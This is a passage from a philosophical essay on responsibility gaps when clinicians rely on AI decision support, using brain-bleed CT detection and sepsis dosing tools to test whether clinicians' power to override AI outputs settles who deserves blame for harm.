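# Responsibility gaps in medical decisions shared by clinicians and AI, and whether override rights close them

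## Responsibility, AI advice and the power to override

Clinical decision support systems are programs that give a clinician a prediction, classification or recommendation about a patient. Some apply rules that people wrote, such as one that warns when two drugs interact. Others learn their rules from the records and scans of past patients, and people usually mean these when they say "the AI". With either kind, a doctor or nurse normally makes the final decision. But if the clinician accepts wrong advice and the patient is harmed, it can be hard to say who deserves the blame. Philosophers say there is a responsibility gap when a harm seems to warrant blame but no person meets the conditions for deserving it. A common reply is that medicine has no such gap, because the clinician could have rejected the advice and is therefore responsible for the result. Whether that reply works depends largely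 on what "responsible" and "override" mean, and people use both words in several senses.

### How the advice reaches the clinician

The software usually has no direct contact with the patient. It processes data the hospital already holds, such as a scan, blood results or the notes, and returns an output to the clinician in charge, who either acts on it or makes a different decision. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* (Smith, Birchley and Ives, 2023) gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which worked through a cancer patient's record and returned a ranked list of treatments. An IBM consultant quoted in the paper insisted that Watson made recommendations and did not decide what a doctor should do.

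The work is not cleanly divided between an AI system that advises and a doctor who decides. AI Clinician, an experimental system from Imperial College London for treating sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), uses 48 features from a patient's electronic record to recommend doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for each four-hour window. The doctor still chooses the dose, but Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) point out in *Artificial intelligence in health care* that the software has already interpreted the data, which is a large part of the thinking.

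American law also assumes that professionals weigh the advice they receive. Congress exempted some decision support software from the rules for medical devices. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), one criterion for the exemption is that the professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. Software that counts as a device needs FDA authorisation unless another exemption applies. The FDA's list of authorised AI-enabled devices has grown to about 1,450, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology.

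Clinicians now encounter such tools routinely. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72 per cent of physicians reported using at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48 per cent in 2024. Much of that use is for paperwork and research summaries; only 17 per cent used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12 per cent. ASTP (2025), the US government's health technology office, found that 71 per cent of non-federal American hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Chat-style reference tools have spread faster still. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, from October 2026, reports that monthly users of one such tool, OpenEvidence, rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About half of the queries concerned clinical decisions, often in fields outside the clinician's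 own specialty, where they are presumably least able to notice a bad answer.

AI outputs are also getting longer. *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes an investigational tool from the company Aidoc that drafts an entire radiology report from the images. Radiologists accept such a tool's advice by signing the draft and override it by rewriting some or all of it.

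### A head scan and its four outcomes

A patient arrives at an emergency department after a fall and has a CT scan of the head. An AI highlights suspicious regions on the scan and estimates the probability of bleeding. A radiologist looks at the images and the estimate, then decides what to report. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to explain human oversight of AI and lists what can go wrong: the radiologist misses a bleed, the diagnosis comes late, or a healthy patient receives unnecessary treatment.

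Singapore General Hospital runs a tool of roughly this kind. According to Yap (2026), in *With AI tool, SGH detects brain bleeding from CT scans*, the software, iScreen, processes a scan in about six minutes, while radiologists need 30 minutes to an hour for an urgent case. If it finds signs of a bleed, it texts the neuroradiologist and the attending doctor, and the neuroradiologist reviews that scan ahead of the others in the queue. The share of bleeding cases that waited more than an hour for a report fell from 14.6 to 5 per cent.

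On 3,475 scans from late 2025, the tool's sensitivity, the share of real bleeds it catches, was 93.1 per cent, so it missed about seven in every hundred bleeds. (Yap's article describes the remaining 6.9 per cent as false alarms, which sensitivity does not measure.) The hospital takes about 50 head scans a day, and roughly a tenth show bleeding. If the sensitivity holds up in daily use, the tool will miss about one bleed every three days, which a radiologist would have to find without its help.

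Since the radiologist can accept or reject the output, and the output can be right or wrong, a case can end in four ways.

| Outcome | In the head scan | Who might be blamed for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Followed and the AI was right | The score is high, the radiologist reports a bleed, and the patient has one | Nobody |
| Followed and the AI was wrong | The score is low, the radiologist reports a clear scan, and the patient is bleeding | The radiologist, the developer, the hospital that chose the tool, or nobody |
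| Overrode and the AI was wrong | The score is low, but the radiologist sees a bleed and reports it | Nobody, though the developer may have a miss to explain |
| Overrode and the AI was right | The score is high, the radiologist dismisses it, and the patient is bleeding | The radiologist first, and perhaps the hospital if constant false alarms had taught staff to ignore the tool |

The AI can also flag a bleed in a healthy brain, and the radiologist may agree. Blame seems easiest to assign when a radiologist dismisses a correct warning, since the right answer was on the screen. It is hardest to assign when the radiologist follows a wrong warning, which is where people suspect a responsibility gap.

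The table sorts cases with hindsight. When making the decision, the radiologist has only a score and the images, and, as Smith and colleagues stress, risks a mistake whether following the advice or departing from it. The word "followed" also covers two different ways of working. A radiologist who studies the images, finds nothing and so agrees with the low score may produce the same report as one who glances at the score and signs.

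### What "responsible" can mean

Suppose the score was low, the radiologist reported a clear scan, and the patient died of the bleed. Was the radiologist responsible? *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes different senses of the word, starting from a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

The weakest claim is that the radiologist caused the death. Porter and colleagues adopt a test on which something is a cause if it was a necessary element in a set of conditions that together sufficed for the result. The radiologist's report and the AI's low score both meet this test, and the developer's choice of training scans may too. None of this implies fault, since a storm can also cause a death. But people associate the word "cause" with blame, so NHS England guidance advises patient safety investigators to avoid it altogether.

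A duty exists before anything goes wrong. The radiologist had a duty to read the scan with care, and the hospital had a duty to check that the tool worked on patients like its own. Porter and colleagues add that whoever assigns a duty should make it clear, achievable and compatible with the person's other duties. A duty to re-examine every scan from scratch in half the time needed would not be achievable.

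After the death, the family may ask the radiologist why the report gave the all-clear. The radiologist is answerable if he or she owes them an explanation, whether or not that explanation satisfies anyone. The bleed may have been too faint for any competent reader to see. To be blameworthy, the radiologist must also have acted wrongly without an adequate excuse, for example by signing the report without opening the images.

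Finally, liability is a legal duty to pay or to suffer a penalty. Under negligence law, the family would have to show that the radiologist owed the patient a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the duty covered that kind of harm. An employer can be liable for an employee's negligence, so the hospital may have to pay for the missed bleed even if its managers did nothing wrong. Someone can also deserve blame without being liable. A radiologist who signs reports all night without reading them deserves blame even if every score was correct and no patient has grounds to sue.

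The AI appears in this scheme only as a cause and as something with a task to perform. Philosophers give various reasons for leaving it out of the rest of the scheme, including that it lacks consciousness or understanding. Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system cannot choose not to act as it does. No legal system treats an AI system as a person either. So if anyone is to blame for the missed bleed, it is a human being or an institution.

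### The control and knowledge conditions

People who have caused harm tend to say either that they could not help it or that they did not know. Aristotle recognised both excuses in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (fourth century BCE), where he held that praise and blame belong to voluntary acts and that force or ignorance can make an act involuntary. Later philosophers turned these excuses into two requirements for deserving blame. The person must have had enough control over the act (the control condition), and must have understood, or been in a position where they should have understood, what they were doing and what might follow (the knowledge condition, or epistemic condition).

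The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* sets out one standard reading of control, on which a person has control when they could have done otherwise. A radiologist who has the images open, a few minutes to spare and the freedom to write the report as they see fit has this control over the report, but nobody in the reading room has it over how the AI arrived at its score.

Knowledge is more complicated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four things a person may need to be aware of: the act itself, its moral significance, its likely consequences and the alternatives to it. The radiologist may therefore need to be aware that they are clearing this patient's scan, that doing so after a careless reading wrongs the patient, that an untreated bleed can kill, and that they could report something else or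 ask a colleague. Philosophers disagree about how conscious this awareness must be. A radiologist might know that the tool misses small bleeds but not be thinking about it at four in the morning. Those who require conscious awareness at the moment of acting would say that this radiologist has at least part of an excuse. Their opponents reply that people could then escape blame by not thinking about what they do, which seems wrong.

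Ignorance does not always excuse people from blame. In an example from the same encyclopedia entry, John presses a wall button that he thinks is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she breaks an arm. If John had thrown away the manual unread or ignored a warning sign above the button, most philosophers would still blame him, and would trace the blame back to that earlier failure. The same reasoning applies to a radiologist who skipped the training session on what the tool tends to miss. Habli and colleagues make a similar point about control, holding that a person who lost control through their own recklessness is still to blame.

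Meeting both conditions does not make a person blameworthy. According to Porter and colleagues, someone who meets them is the author of what happened, and others may fairly ask that person for reasons. Blame also requires that the person fell short of a duty or of the care that people owe one another. A radiologist who chooses freely, understands the risk and takes every reasonable precaution can still be wrong without being to blame.

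Habli and colleagues think that a clinician using an assistive AI meets both conditions for responsibility for the final choice, but does not securely meet either condition for the software's earlier internal processing. The argument for a responsibility gap starts from this difference.

### Three things called "override"

A clinician overrides an AI by making a decision contrary to its output. The "power to override" may mean the technical ability to do this, permission to do it, or protection for doing it, and a radiologist can have one of these without the others.

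The technical ability to override depends on software and workflow. The radiologist can type "acute haemorrhage" beside a low score, and the system will file the report. Permission comes from the employer or the law, such as a hospital policy that lets the radiologist override the AI without a supervisor's approval. Protection means that nobody may punish the radiologist for overriding. A radiologist who has both the ability and permission to override may still find at the annual review that a manager has counted every disagreement with the AI against them.

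The *Right to Override Act*, a bill two U.S. senators introduced in October 2025, has one provision that lets clinicians override AI and another that protects them when they do. It would stop employers from punishing a clinician for a proper override, but records of who followed the AI and who departed from it could still come out in a malpractice case. The value of an override right therefore depends on who is barred from punishing the clinician who uses it, and for what.

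An override also applies to only one output at a time. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the radiologist, who corrects the report on a single patient, from the developer, who monitors performance across many patients and retrains the model, and the compliance officer, who can order that retraining. A radiologist who rejects the same kind of false alarm for fifty patients protects those patients, but the rejections do not change the software used for the next one.

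The power to override can look like an answer to the question of blame, because a radiologist who could have rejected the AI's low score could have done otherwise, as the control condition requires. The knowledge condition is less clearly met, since being able to reject a score does not tell the radiologist when it is wrong. Lawmakers nonetheless rely heavily on the person who holds this power. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems to guard against risks that remain despite technical safeguards. When the overseer accepts a wrong output and a patient dies, the family, the hospital and perhaps a court will want to know whose fault it was. Does having the power to reject an output make the overseer blameworthy for accepting it?

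## How a responsibility gap can arise, and the case that none does

Whether a clinician's power to reject an AI's output settles who is to blame depends on why philosophers thought there might be no one to blame. They took up the question well before AI was common in hospitals. In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that learning machines had upset the usual way of deciding who is responsible for what a machine does. One of his examples was a program for diagnosing lung cancer.

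### The argument from control

Someone who burns their house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, because everybody knows candles can start fires. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected that. More complicated machines come with a manual that describes how they will behave, and an operator who switches one on accepts responsibility for that behaviour. Matthias suggests that the maker in effect transfers control to the operator through the manual.

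No manual can do this for a machine that learns. A programmer can read a rule-based program line by line and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large array of numbers that nobody can read in that way, so the only way to find out how it will handle a new case is to try it. Some systems also go on learning in use, by trial and error, and such a system has to make errors in order to improve. Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

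1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it. That means knowing the relevant facts and being free to act on them in more than one way.
2. What a learning machine does in a particular case depends on what it has learned, and neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control this.
3. So neither of them deserves blame when the machine's behaviour causes harm.
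4. Nobody else had more control than they did.
5. So nobody can fairly take the blame, even though people feel that somebody should.

Matthias did not expect society to give up such machines, and doing so would have a drawback. Daniel Tigard's *Big Data and the Threat to Moral Responsibility in Healthcare* (2022) cites a 2016 test on images of breast cancer that might have spread. Human diagnosis scored 96.6 per cent on a measure of accuracy and a deep-learning system scored 92.5 per cent, but the two combined scored 99.5 per cent. A hospital that refused the system so that it would always have someone to blame would accept more wrong diagnoses.

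The lung cancer program looked for cancer cells in biopsy images. Its designers had made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. Suppose it misdiagnoses a healthy person with cancer. Matthias thinks it would be unfair to blame the programmers, because they had favored the less harmful kind of error and everyone knew the program's limits beforehand. In a footnote, he considers having an expert check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He rejects this remedy because the program was meant for places that had no expert, and he adds that nobody would need such machines if an expert could be present wherever one was used.

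Hospitals, by contrast, routinely have an expert work alongside the AI. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in the United States, reports that healthcare AI marketed as autonomous currently works under near-total human oversight. So the operator in a hospital usually has some control, and anyone who claims there is a responsibility gap there has to argue that this control is not enough.

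The premise about prediction also covers both single errors and error rates. A developer cannot say which patients a tool will fail, but can often say roughly how many, as with the brain-bleed detector in Singapore. Matthias replies (in another footnote) that a statistic is no guarantee against errors and therefore no help in deciding who is responsible. That conclusion seems hasty, because people who release a tool knowing its miss rate have made a decision that others can ask them to defend. They may deserve blame if the rate was needlessly high or if they hid it. Matthias allows that a manufacturer of self-adjusting lifts might be responsible for selling them without proper warnings. But knowing the rate does not put the developer at fault for each missed bleed, just as a surgeon who knows that one operation in a hundred goes wrong is not at fault each time one does. The argument is therefore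 much stronger for a single error than for the decision to use a tool that makes errors.

### Sparrow's search for a culprit

Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion by elimination in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous military aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and asked whom a court should try for the war crime.

Sparrow argues that if the designers warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the army took on that risk by using it. And if the weapon learns from experience, its choices may owe as much to that experience as to its program. He compares blaming the designers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He accepts that the commanding officer should stand trial if the weapon is merely unpredictable, as an officer might for shells that land in the wrong place. But if the weapon really selects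 its own targets, the officer would be punished for a choice they did not make. Sparrow also argues that nobody can hold the machine responsible unless they can punish it, which requires that it can suffer. He concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths it causes.

Only part of this applies to medicine. A program that scores a head scan for bleeding has nothing like the beliefs and aims of Sparrow's imaginary aircraft. It is merely unpredictable, and by Sparrow's reasoning a hospital that buys a tool with a known miss rate accepts the risk of misses, as an artillery officer accepts the risk of stray shells. Medicine also has no rule that someone must be responsible for every death, so a real gap would count against using the tool but would not by itself rule it out.

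Sparrow's remarks about fighter pilots are closer to clinical practice. Engineers were developing systems that turn radar data into icons on the pilot's display, marking each aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire, but relies on the icon. Sparrow asks whether the pilot is still responsible for the consequences if the icon is wrong. He thinks a version of the problem arises even when a human makes the final decision. A radiologist is better placed than the pilot because they can look at the scan themselves, but a doctor who receives a predicted risk or a recommended dose may be in a similar position to the pilot.

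### The sepsis dose

AI Clinician, an experimental system that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, is a good test of Matthias's argument. It learned from the records of past patients, and when Habli and colleagues wrote about it in 2020, nobody had yet followed its advice in treating anyone. It does not experiment on patients, so Matthias's point about machines that must make errors to improve has little force here, but his point about opacity still applies.

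The doctor still chooses the dose, so Habli and colleagues see the difficulty in the software's part of the work. The doctor cannot change the calculation while it is running or be sure that it reflects their aims for the patient. The electronic record does not capture every change in a patient's fluids, so the software might recommend more fluid when the doctor can see that the patient already has too much. It also uses only the patient's present state and ignores earlier ones, so it might recommend a sudden change in a drug that doctors would normally adjust gradually.

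The developers cannot build everything that matters in intensive care into a model, so the software has fewer kinds of information than the doctor has. They also have no fixed standard to design for, because doctors disagree about how to treat sepsis and the preferred balance between fluids and drugs has been changing.

| Person | Control | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Chooses the dose, but cannot alter how the software arrives at its recommendation | Knows the patient, but not how the software weighed the data |
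| Developer | Designs the software, but cannot specify every clinical situation and does not give the dose | Knows how the software learned, but often not why it produced this output or what the best treatment would have been |

Neither the doctor nor the developer completely fails the control condition or the knowledge condition for responsibility. Habli and colleagues say only that nobody involved "robustly" meets these conditions for the AI's decisions. The doctor's better excuse is probably ignorance, because the choice of dose was still theirs, while the developer's is probably lack of control.

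Suppose the doctor follows a recommendation for more fluid, the recommendation is wrong, and the patient dies. If the patient was visibly overloaded with fluid, the doctor ignored the evidence and deserves blame. If nothing at the bedside contradicted the recommendation, the doctor can point that out, and the developer can say that no one could have foreseen this case. Telling the doctor to check more carefully does little to help. As Habli and colleagues point out, a doctor who works out the right dose independently every time gains little from the software, while one who accepts its advice blindly has even less control and knowledge than before.

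One objection is that doctors routinely rely on things they do not understand. Few clinicians, for example, know how the software that processes a CT scan works. *Diffused responsibility* (Bleher and Braun, 2022) discusses a version of this objection from the philosopher Alex London, who argues that doctors' own decisions are often no easier to explain than a machine's, and that careful testing matters more than explanation. That seems right as far as it goes. The doctor needs to know how likely the advice is to be good for this patient, and a trial can show that even if nobody knows how the tool reached its advice. But the doctor's excuse then depends on the evidence. Following a well-tested tool may be reasonable, but following one that nobody has tried on patients looks more like negligence, for which someone can be blamed.

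### A gap or an accident?

Medicine has always had harms for which nobody deserves blame. A patient with no known allergy can die after a first dose of penicillin that any competent doctor would have given. Matthias gives a similar example. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute signal delay, and loses it in a hole. Nobody is responsible for losing the vehicle, and society bears the loss.

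So a harm without a culprit is a responsibility gap only if it also seems to call for blame. In the penicillin case, the family's wish to blame someone ought to fade once they learn the facts. Sparrow says that a human who did what the aircraft in his example did would face a war crimes charge at once. This suggests a rough test for whether the wish to blame should persist when an AI was involved, which is whether a person who made the same error in its place would deserve blame.

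By this test, there is no responsibility gap in the case of the radiologist who followed a wrongly low score and cleared the scan of a patient who then died. If the bleed was too faint for anyone to see, a human adviser would have missed it too, and the death was an accident. If the bleed was obvious, a human adviser who missed it would deserve blame, but so does the radiologist, who had the images open.

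The hard case lies between these two. Suppose a specialist in brain imaging should have seen the bleed, but the general radiologist on duty could reasonably miss it. The radiologist looked carefully, was unsure, and gave some weight to the tool's score, which had been reliable for months. The hospital had tested the tool, and the developer had published its miss rate. If a human specialist had carelessly given the same wrong advice, that specialist would deserve blame. Here the advice came from software, and the radiologist, hospital and developer all behaved reasonably.

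A sceptic can answer that even careful specialists miss some bleeds. The human adviser in the example deserves blame only for carelessness, and since software cannot be careless, the death is on this view an accident. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a similar argument by the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller. Society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse through nobody's fault, as long as engineers have kept the risks as low as they can, both overall and for each person, and the argument is that AI should be treated the same way. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes what needs proving. People have a fair idea of what reasonable care means for a bridge, but they are still arguing about what it means for an AI system with many makers and users. Until they settle that, it will often be unclear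 whether a missed bleed was an accident or the result of negligence.

### Nobody to blame, or too many people

In the hard case of the head scan, nobody is blameworthy. Often, though, many people contributed to the harm and none of them stands out as the one to blame. Bleher and Braun call this diffusion of responsibility, and think the term describes medical AI better than "responsibility gap" does.

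Their example is a digital tumour board. An ordinary tumour board is a meeting at which oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and surgeons agree on a cancer patient's treatment. The digital version is a neural network trained on doctors' past decisions about breast cancer. It scores surgery, radiotherapy and drug treatment for a new patient and lists similar past cases. Suppose it recommends surgery for a woman whose general health makes an operation dangerous. Her doctor disagrees but follows the recommendation because the system has always been right before, and the patient is seriously harmed.

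The doctor acted against their own judgement. The developers built a system that gave too little weight to the patient's general health, a company sold it, and the hospital decided to use it. The AI adds to the many people who already share responsibility in a hospital. In an ordinary German hospital, as Bleher and Braun describe it, the head physician is legally responsible for the department and the management for staff and equipment, and the patient can also sue the doctor who treated her.

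Bleher and Braun accept that gaps occur, but attribute them to diffusion of responsibility that nobody has managed properly, much as bystanders at an emergency may each leave it to someone else to help. If they are right, hospitals can prevent gaps by building in ways to monitor the system, involving patients and staff in its design, and deciding in advance how to deal with errors and complaints. This is persuasive where somebody did something wrong, since an investigation may find out who. It is less persuasive for a void, where nobody is blameworthy. A hospital can appoint someone to answer the family's questions or pay compensation, but the appointment does not make that person blameworthy.

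Kiener (2025) goes further and argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap, with many people responsible for the harm. Whether this is right depends largely on what "responsible" means. The doctor, the developer and the hospital plausibly all owe the woman an explanation. Whether they all also deserve blame depends on what each did and knew, so all of them could be answerable without any of them being blameworthy.

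Interviews by Aránguiz Dias and colleagues suggest how responsibility becomes diffuse. People in healthcare did not agree on the meaning of "agentic" AI, the industry's current term for systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. They argue that this disagreement lets developers, hospitals and regulators each place responsibility elsewhere. Twenty interviews cannot show how often that happens after a patient is harmed, but they suggest that some of the confusion is unrelated to neural networks and that clearer definitions and contracts would reduce it.

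### Four gaps

The gaps discussed so far concern blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that AI can also create gaps in other kinds of responsibility, and they distinguish four types of gap.

Matthias and Sparrow had the culpability gap in mind, in which harm occurs and everyone who might deserve blame has a good excuse. A clinical case would be the sepsis patient who dies after a reasonable doctor follows reasonable-looking advice. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci stress that this gap is not new. Large organisations have long produced harms to which many people contributed but for which no individual seems blameworthy, which theorists call the problem of many hands. AI adds more contributors and makes it harder for any of them to see what they are doing.

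A patient may want an explanation more than someone to blame. The moral accountability gap, a gap in answerability in the terms used earlier, arises when people can no longer explain their decisions to one another. The paper's example is a doctor who uses an AI to make a diagnosis and cannot tell the patient what it is based on. This gap can arise even when the diagnosis is correct and nobody has been harmed. It also affects colleagues. Two doctors who disagree can look at each other's evidence and perhaps settle the matter, but a doctor who disagrees with an algorithm cannot do this, as Tigard notes, drawing on work by Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens.

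Public bodies owe explanations to citizens as well as to patients. A public hospital might use a company's software to rank people waiting for surgery. Much of the discretion could then move from the consultant, who used to set the order and could defend it, to the programmers who turned the policy into code and the analysts who chose the data. Few people outside the company may know who they are, and the company may treat its methods as a trade secret. If neither patients nor their elected representatives can find out why some people wait longer, there is a public accountability gap.

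Finally, a gap can arise in active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm. A developer may assume that the hospital will check how the tool performs on local patients, while the hospital assumes that the developer has already done so. Or a nurse may know that she ought to question a recommendation but lack the training or confidence to do it. This gap can exist even when people can be blamed for the harm. If the hospital and the developer each left the check to the other, both may be at fault for what follows.

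The distinctions are useful because a remedy for one gap may do nothing for the others. Software that explains its outputs would help the doctor talk to the patient, but it would not make anyone check the tool's performance. Letting the clinician reject an output bears mainly on culpability and does not oblige a company to disclose how it ranks patients. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want to address all four gaps together by designing technology and institutions for meaningful human control, an idea that also matters to the case for override rights.

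### What the sceptics say

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts the writers in this debate into those who doubt that such gaps exist, those who think they exist but aren't very concerned, and those who think they exist and worry about them. Tigard is the best-known doubter. Peter Königs and John Danaher have questioned whether a gap would be so bad.

Tigard argues that people hold one another responsible in several ways, and that these ways can adapt to new technology. A dog's owner is responsible for the damage it does, even without controlling its every move. In an earlier paper, Tigard used a dilemma to argue that there is no gap, according to Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. Either the harm traces back to a human being, who can be held responsible, or it does not, in which case there was never a fitting target for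 blame and the demand for one was a mistake.

In his chapter on healthcare, Tigard makes more practical suggestions. Hospitals could explain to patients beforehand how these systems work, so that patients do not expect to find one guilty person when something goes wrong. A doctor could take responsibility for a harm without having been at fault. Tigard borrows this idea from the philosopher Elinor Mason, who draws on Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Others would think badly of the driver if he were indifferent. Tigard also suggests that people might hold some machines accountable in a limited sense, by rewarding or penalising their behaviour so that the machines do better in future.

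A doctor who says "I gave that dose, and I will help you find out what went wrong" is doing something valuable, and some patients may need that more than they need someone to blame. But saying it makes the doctor answerable, and no more blameworthy than before. Penalising the software may improve it for later patients, but it is not an apology. The second half of the dilemma comes close to describing a gap while denying that there is one. By the definition Tigard adopts, a gap exists when it seems fitting to hold someone responsible but no one is a fitting target. Showing that there is no fitting target does not explain why holding someone responsible seemed fitting. Tigard also concedes that answerability is under threat, because nobody can give the reasons behind an opaque output.

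Some of this disagreement is about responsibility itself. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, argue that the debate maps onto much older ones about responsibility. In 1962, for example, the philosopher P. F. Strawson explained responsibility through attitudes such as resentment and gratitude and their place in human relationships. Someone who bases responsibility on such attitudes and practices may well agree with Tigard that society can close a gap by changing the practices. Someone who thinks responsibility requires prior control and knowledge, whatever the practices are, will say that new practices cannot make a doctor who lacked either one blameworthy.

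Königs reasonably asks why it would be bad if nobody were to blame. According to Tigard, Königs thinks that people harmed by technology may feel inclined to blame someone, even if it isn't clear that they should. Blame is unpleasant and often undeserved, and it does not cure anyone. If a tool prevents ten deaths and causes one for which nobody is at fault, most patients would presumably still want the hospital to use it.

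The best reply is that blame is useful. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, it gives people a reason to be careful, helps victims obtain compensation and gives their anger a legitimate target. Some of this can be achieved in other ways. An insurance fund can compensate a family without finding anyone at fault, and regulators can penalise companies for unsafe products. The worry about carefulness is also somewhat odd, since people with a genuine excuse have done nothing blameworthy. Still, a developer who expects always to have an excuse has less reason to look hard for faults. The point about anger seems the strongest. People who want someone to blame may look for a scapegoat when nobody deserves blame, a danger on which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite earlier work by Danaher. In a hospital, the most visible candidate is the clinician who accepted the AI's advice. If Königs is right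 that a gap is harmless as long as nobody is blamed to fill it, much depends on whether people can accept that nobody is to blame.

Danaher argues that some gaps are welcome when people face tragic choices, in which every option violates some serious obligation. For example, a doctor with one ventilator and two patients, aged 80 and 50, can save only one of them, and may feel guilty for years about either choice. People cope with such choices by pretending that they are not tragic, by passing them to someone else, or by making them and living with the result. Passing the choice to another person only moves the distress to that person. Delegating it to a machine, which feels no distress, would spare everyone, but only if people don't then look for a human to blame.

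Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices and to systems that are reliable and take account of the moral conflict. Danaher also says people should keep making enough hard decisions themselves to retain the ability. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci raises a serious objection, which Danaher illustrates with hospital managers who let a machine divide up their budget. On this view, the managers are still responsible if the results are bad, because they chose to use the machine. Danaher answers that the decision to delegate can be blameless even when making the tragic choice oneself would leave a moral stain, and that it is unfair to blame anyone for the outcome of a tragic choice.

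Danaher's argument may be a good answer to the question of blame, but the family of the patient who did not get the ventilator will still want an explanation. He even says that an opaque system may sometimes be preferable, because it spares people from seeing exactly how it traded one life against another. Many families would find that hard to accept. His argument also does not apply to most clinical AI. Looking for a bleed on a head scan is not a tragic choice, since reporting the bleed correctly wrongs nobody. The same is usually true of choosing a dose in sepsis, where the doctor's judgment and the software both serve to find the treatment that gives one patient the best chance of surviving.

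## The argument that override authority settles who is to blame

Defenders of human oversight answer Matthias by arguing that the radiologist is responsible, because the radiologist was free to ignore the AI's low score and signed the report that cleared the patient. On this view, it hardly matters that nobody can predict or control what a learning machine will do, because its output can affect the patient only if a doctor accepts it.

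Written out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The radiologist can reject any output and still file a report.
2. The radiologist knows this, and knows that the tool is sometimes wrong.
3. The radiologist has a duty to the patient to report what the scan shows. This duty existed before the hospital bought the tool.
4. So accepting an output is a decision, even if it takes a second and feels like doing nothing.
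5. People answer for the decisions they make in carrying out their duties.
6. So the radiologist answers for accepting a wrong output, and there is no gap.

This argument is stronger than it may look. It holds even if everything Matthias said about neural networks is true, because it depends on control over accepting the score rather than control over the score itself. It also covers the radiologist who says "I just went along with it", since they could have overridden the score instead.

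The argument is hard to resist if "answers" means that the radiologist owes the family an explanation. If it means that the radiologist deserves blame, the argument is missing a step. The power to reject a score gives the radiologist control over accepting it, but they deserve blame for accepting it only if they also had a reason to reject it that they could have seen. Similarly, a driver at a fork can take either road, but nobody blames them for choosing the one that turns out to be flooded unless there was a warning sign, a forecast or some visible water.

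The real test of this argument is the borderline bleed, which a careful but unsure radiologist missed after giving some weight to the low score. Does the authority to override that score show that the radiologist is to blame?

### The last chance to prevent the harm

One argument is that whoever had the last chance to prevent a harm is responsible for it. On this view, the blame falls on the radiologist who used the AI tool, not on the developer who trained it or the hospital that bought it. The argument has some merit, because the last person involved usually knows the most about the particular patient, and the developer can't check scans taken after the tool was built.

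Suppose a factory puts potassium chloride into vials labeled as saline, and a patient dies after a nurse injects it. The nurse had the last chance to prevent the death and was free to refuse, but hardly anyone would blame the nurse, because the vial looked like every other vial of saline. People might if the liquid had been cloudy or the seal broken. Blame therefore depends on whether there was a visible clue, and being last matters only because the last person is often the best placed to notice one.

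The person who decides last may be choosing between options that somebody else set up. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, recall an example in which a captain tells Jim to pick one prisoner to be shot and threatens to shoot them all if he refuses. Jim makes the last decision, but the philosopher Frances Kamm traces responsibility back to the captain, who created the dilemma. Radiology is a far less extreme case, but managers who leave 40 seconds for each scan also shape a decision that somebody else makes.

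People who argue from the last chance to prevent harm also tend to infer that the others are not responsible because the radiologist is. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, rejects that inference. Drawing on the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, he distinguishes being fully responsible from being solely responsible. One person's responsibility doesn't shrink as more people become involved, and the fact that someone else also caused a harm is no excuse. In one of his examples, a self-driving car's software mistakes a gap in the fog for clear weather and speeds up, and the owner has fitted tyres that grip poorly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone, but together they do, and both the engineer and the owner owe the victims an explanation. If the low score and the radiologist's reading worked together in the same way, neither the developer nor the radiologist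 can use the other's part in the death as an excuse.

### Guidance control

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 theory of moral responsibility offers more promising support. It holds that a person is morally responsible for an action only if they had guidance control over it. The theory is about the mechanism, their term for the process that led to the action, such as careful thought, habit or panic. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out what the theory requires.

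The mechanism must be moderately responsive to reasons. This means that a person deciding in this way must be able, across a wide enough range of circumstances, to recognise strong reasons to act or hold back, and to act on them. Someone with agoraphobia may see that a person in the street needs help but be unable to go out. They have an excuse because they can't act on the reason they recognise.

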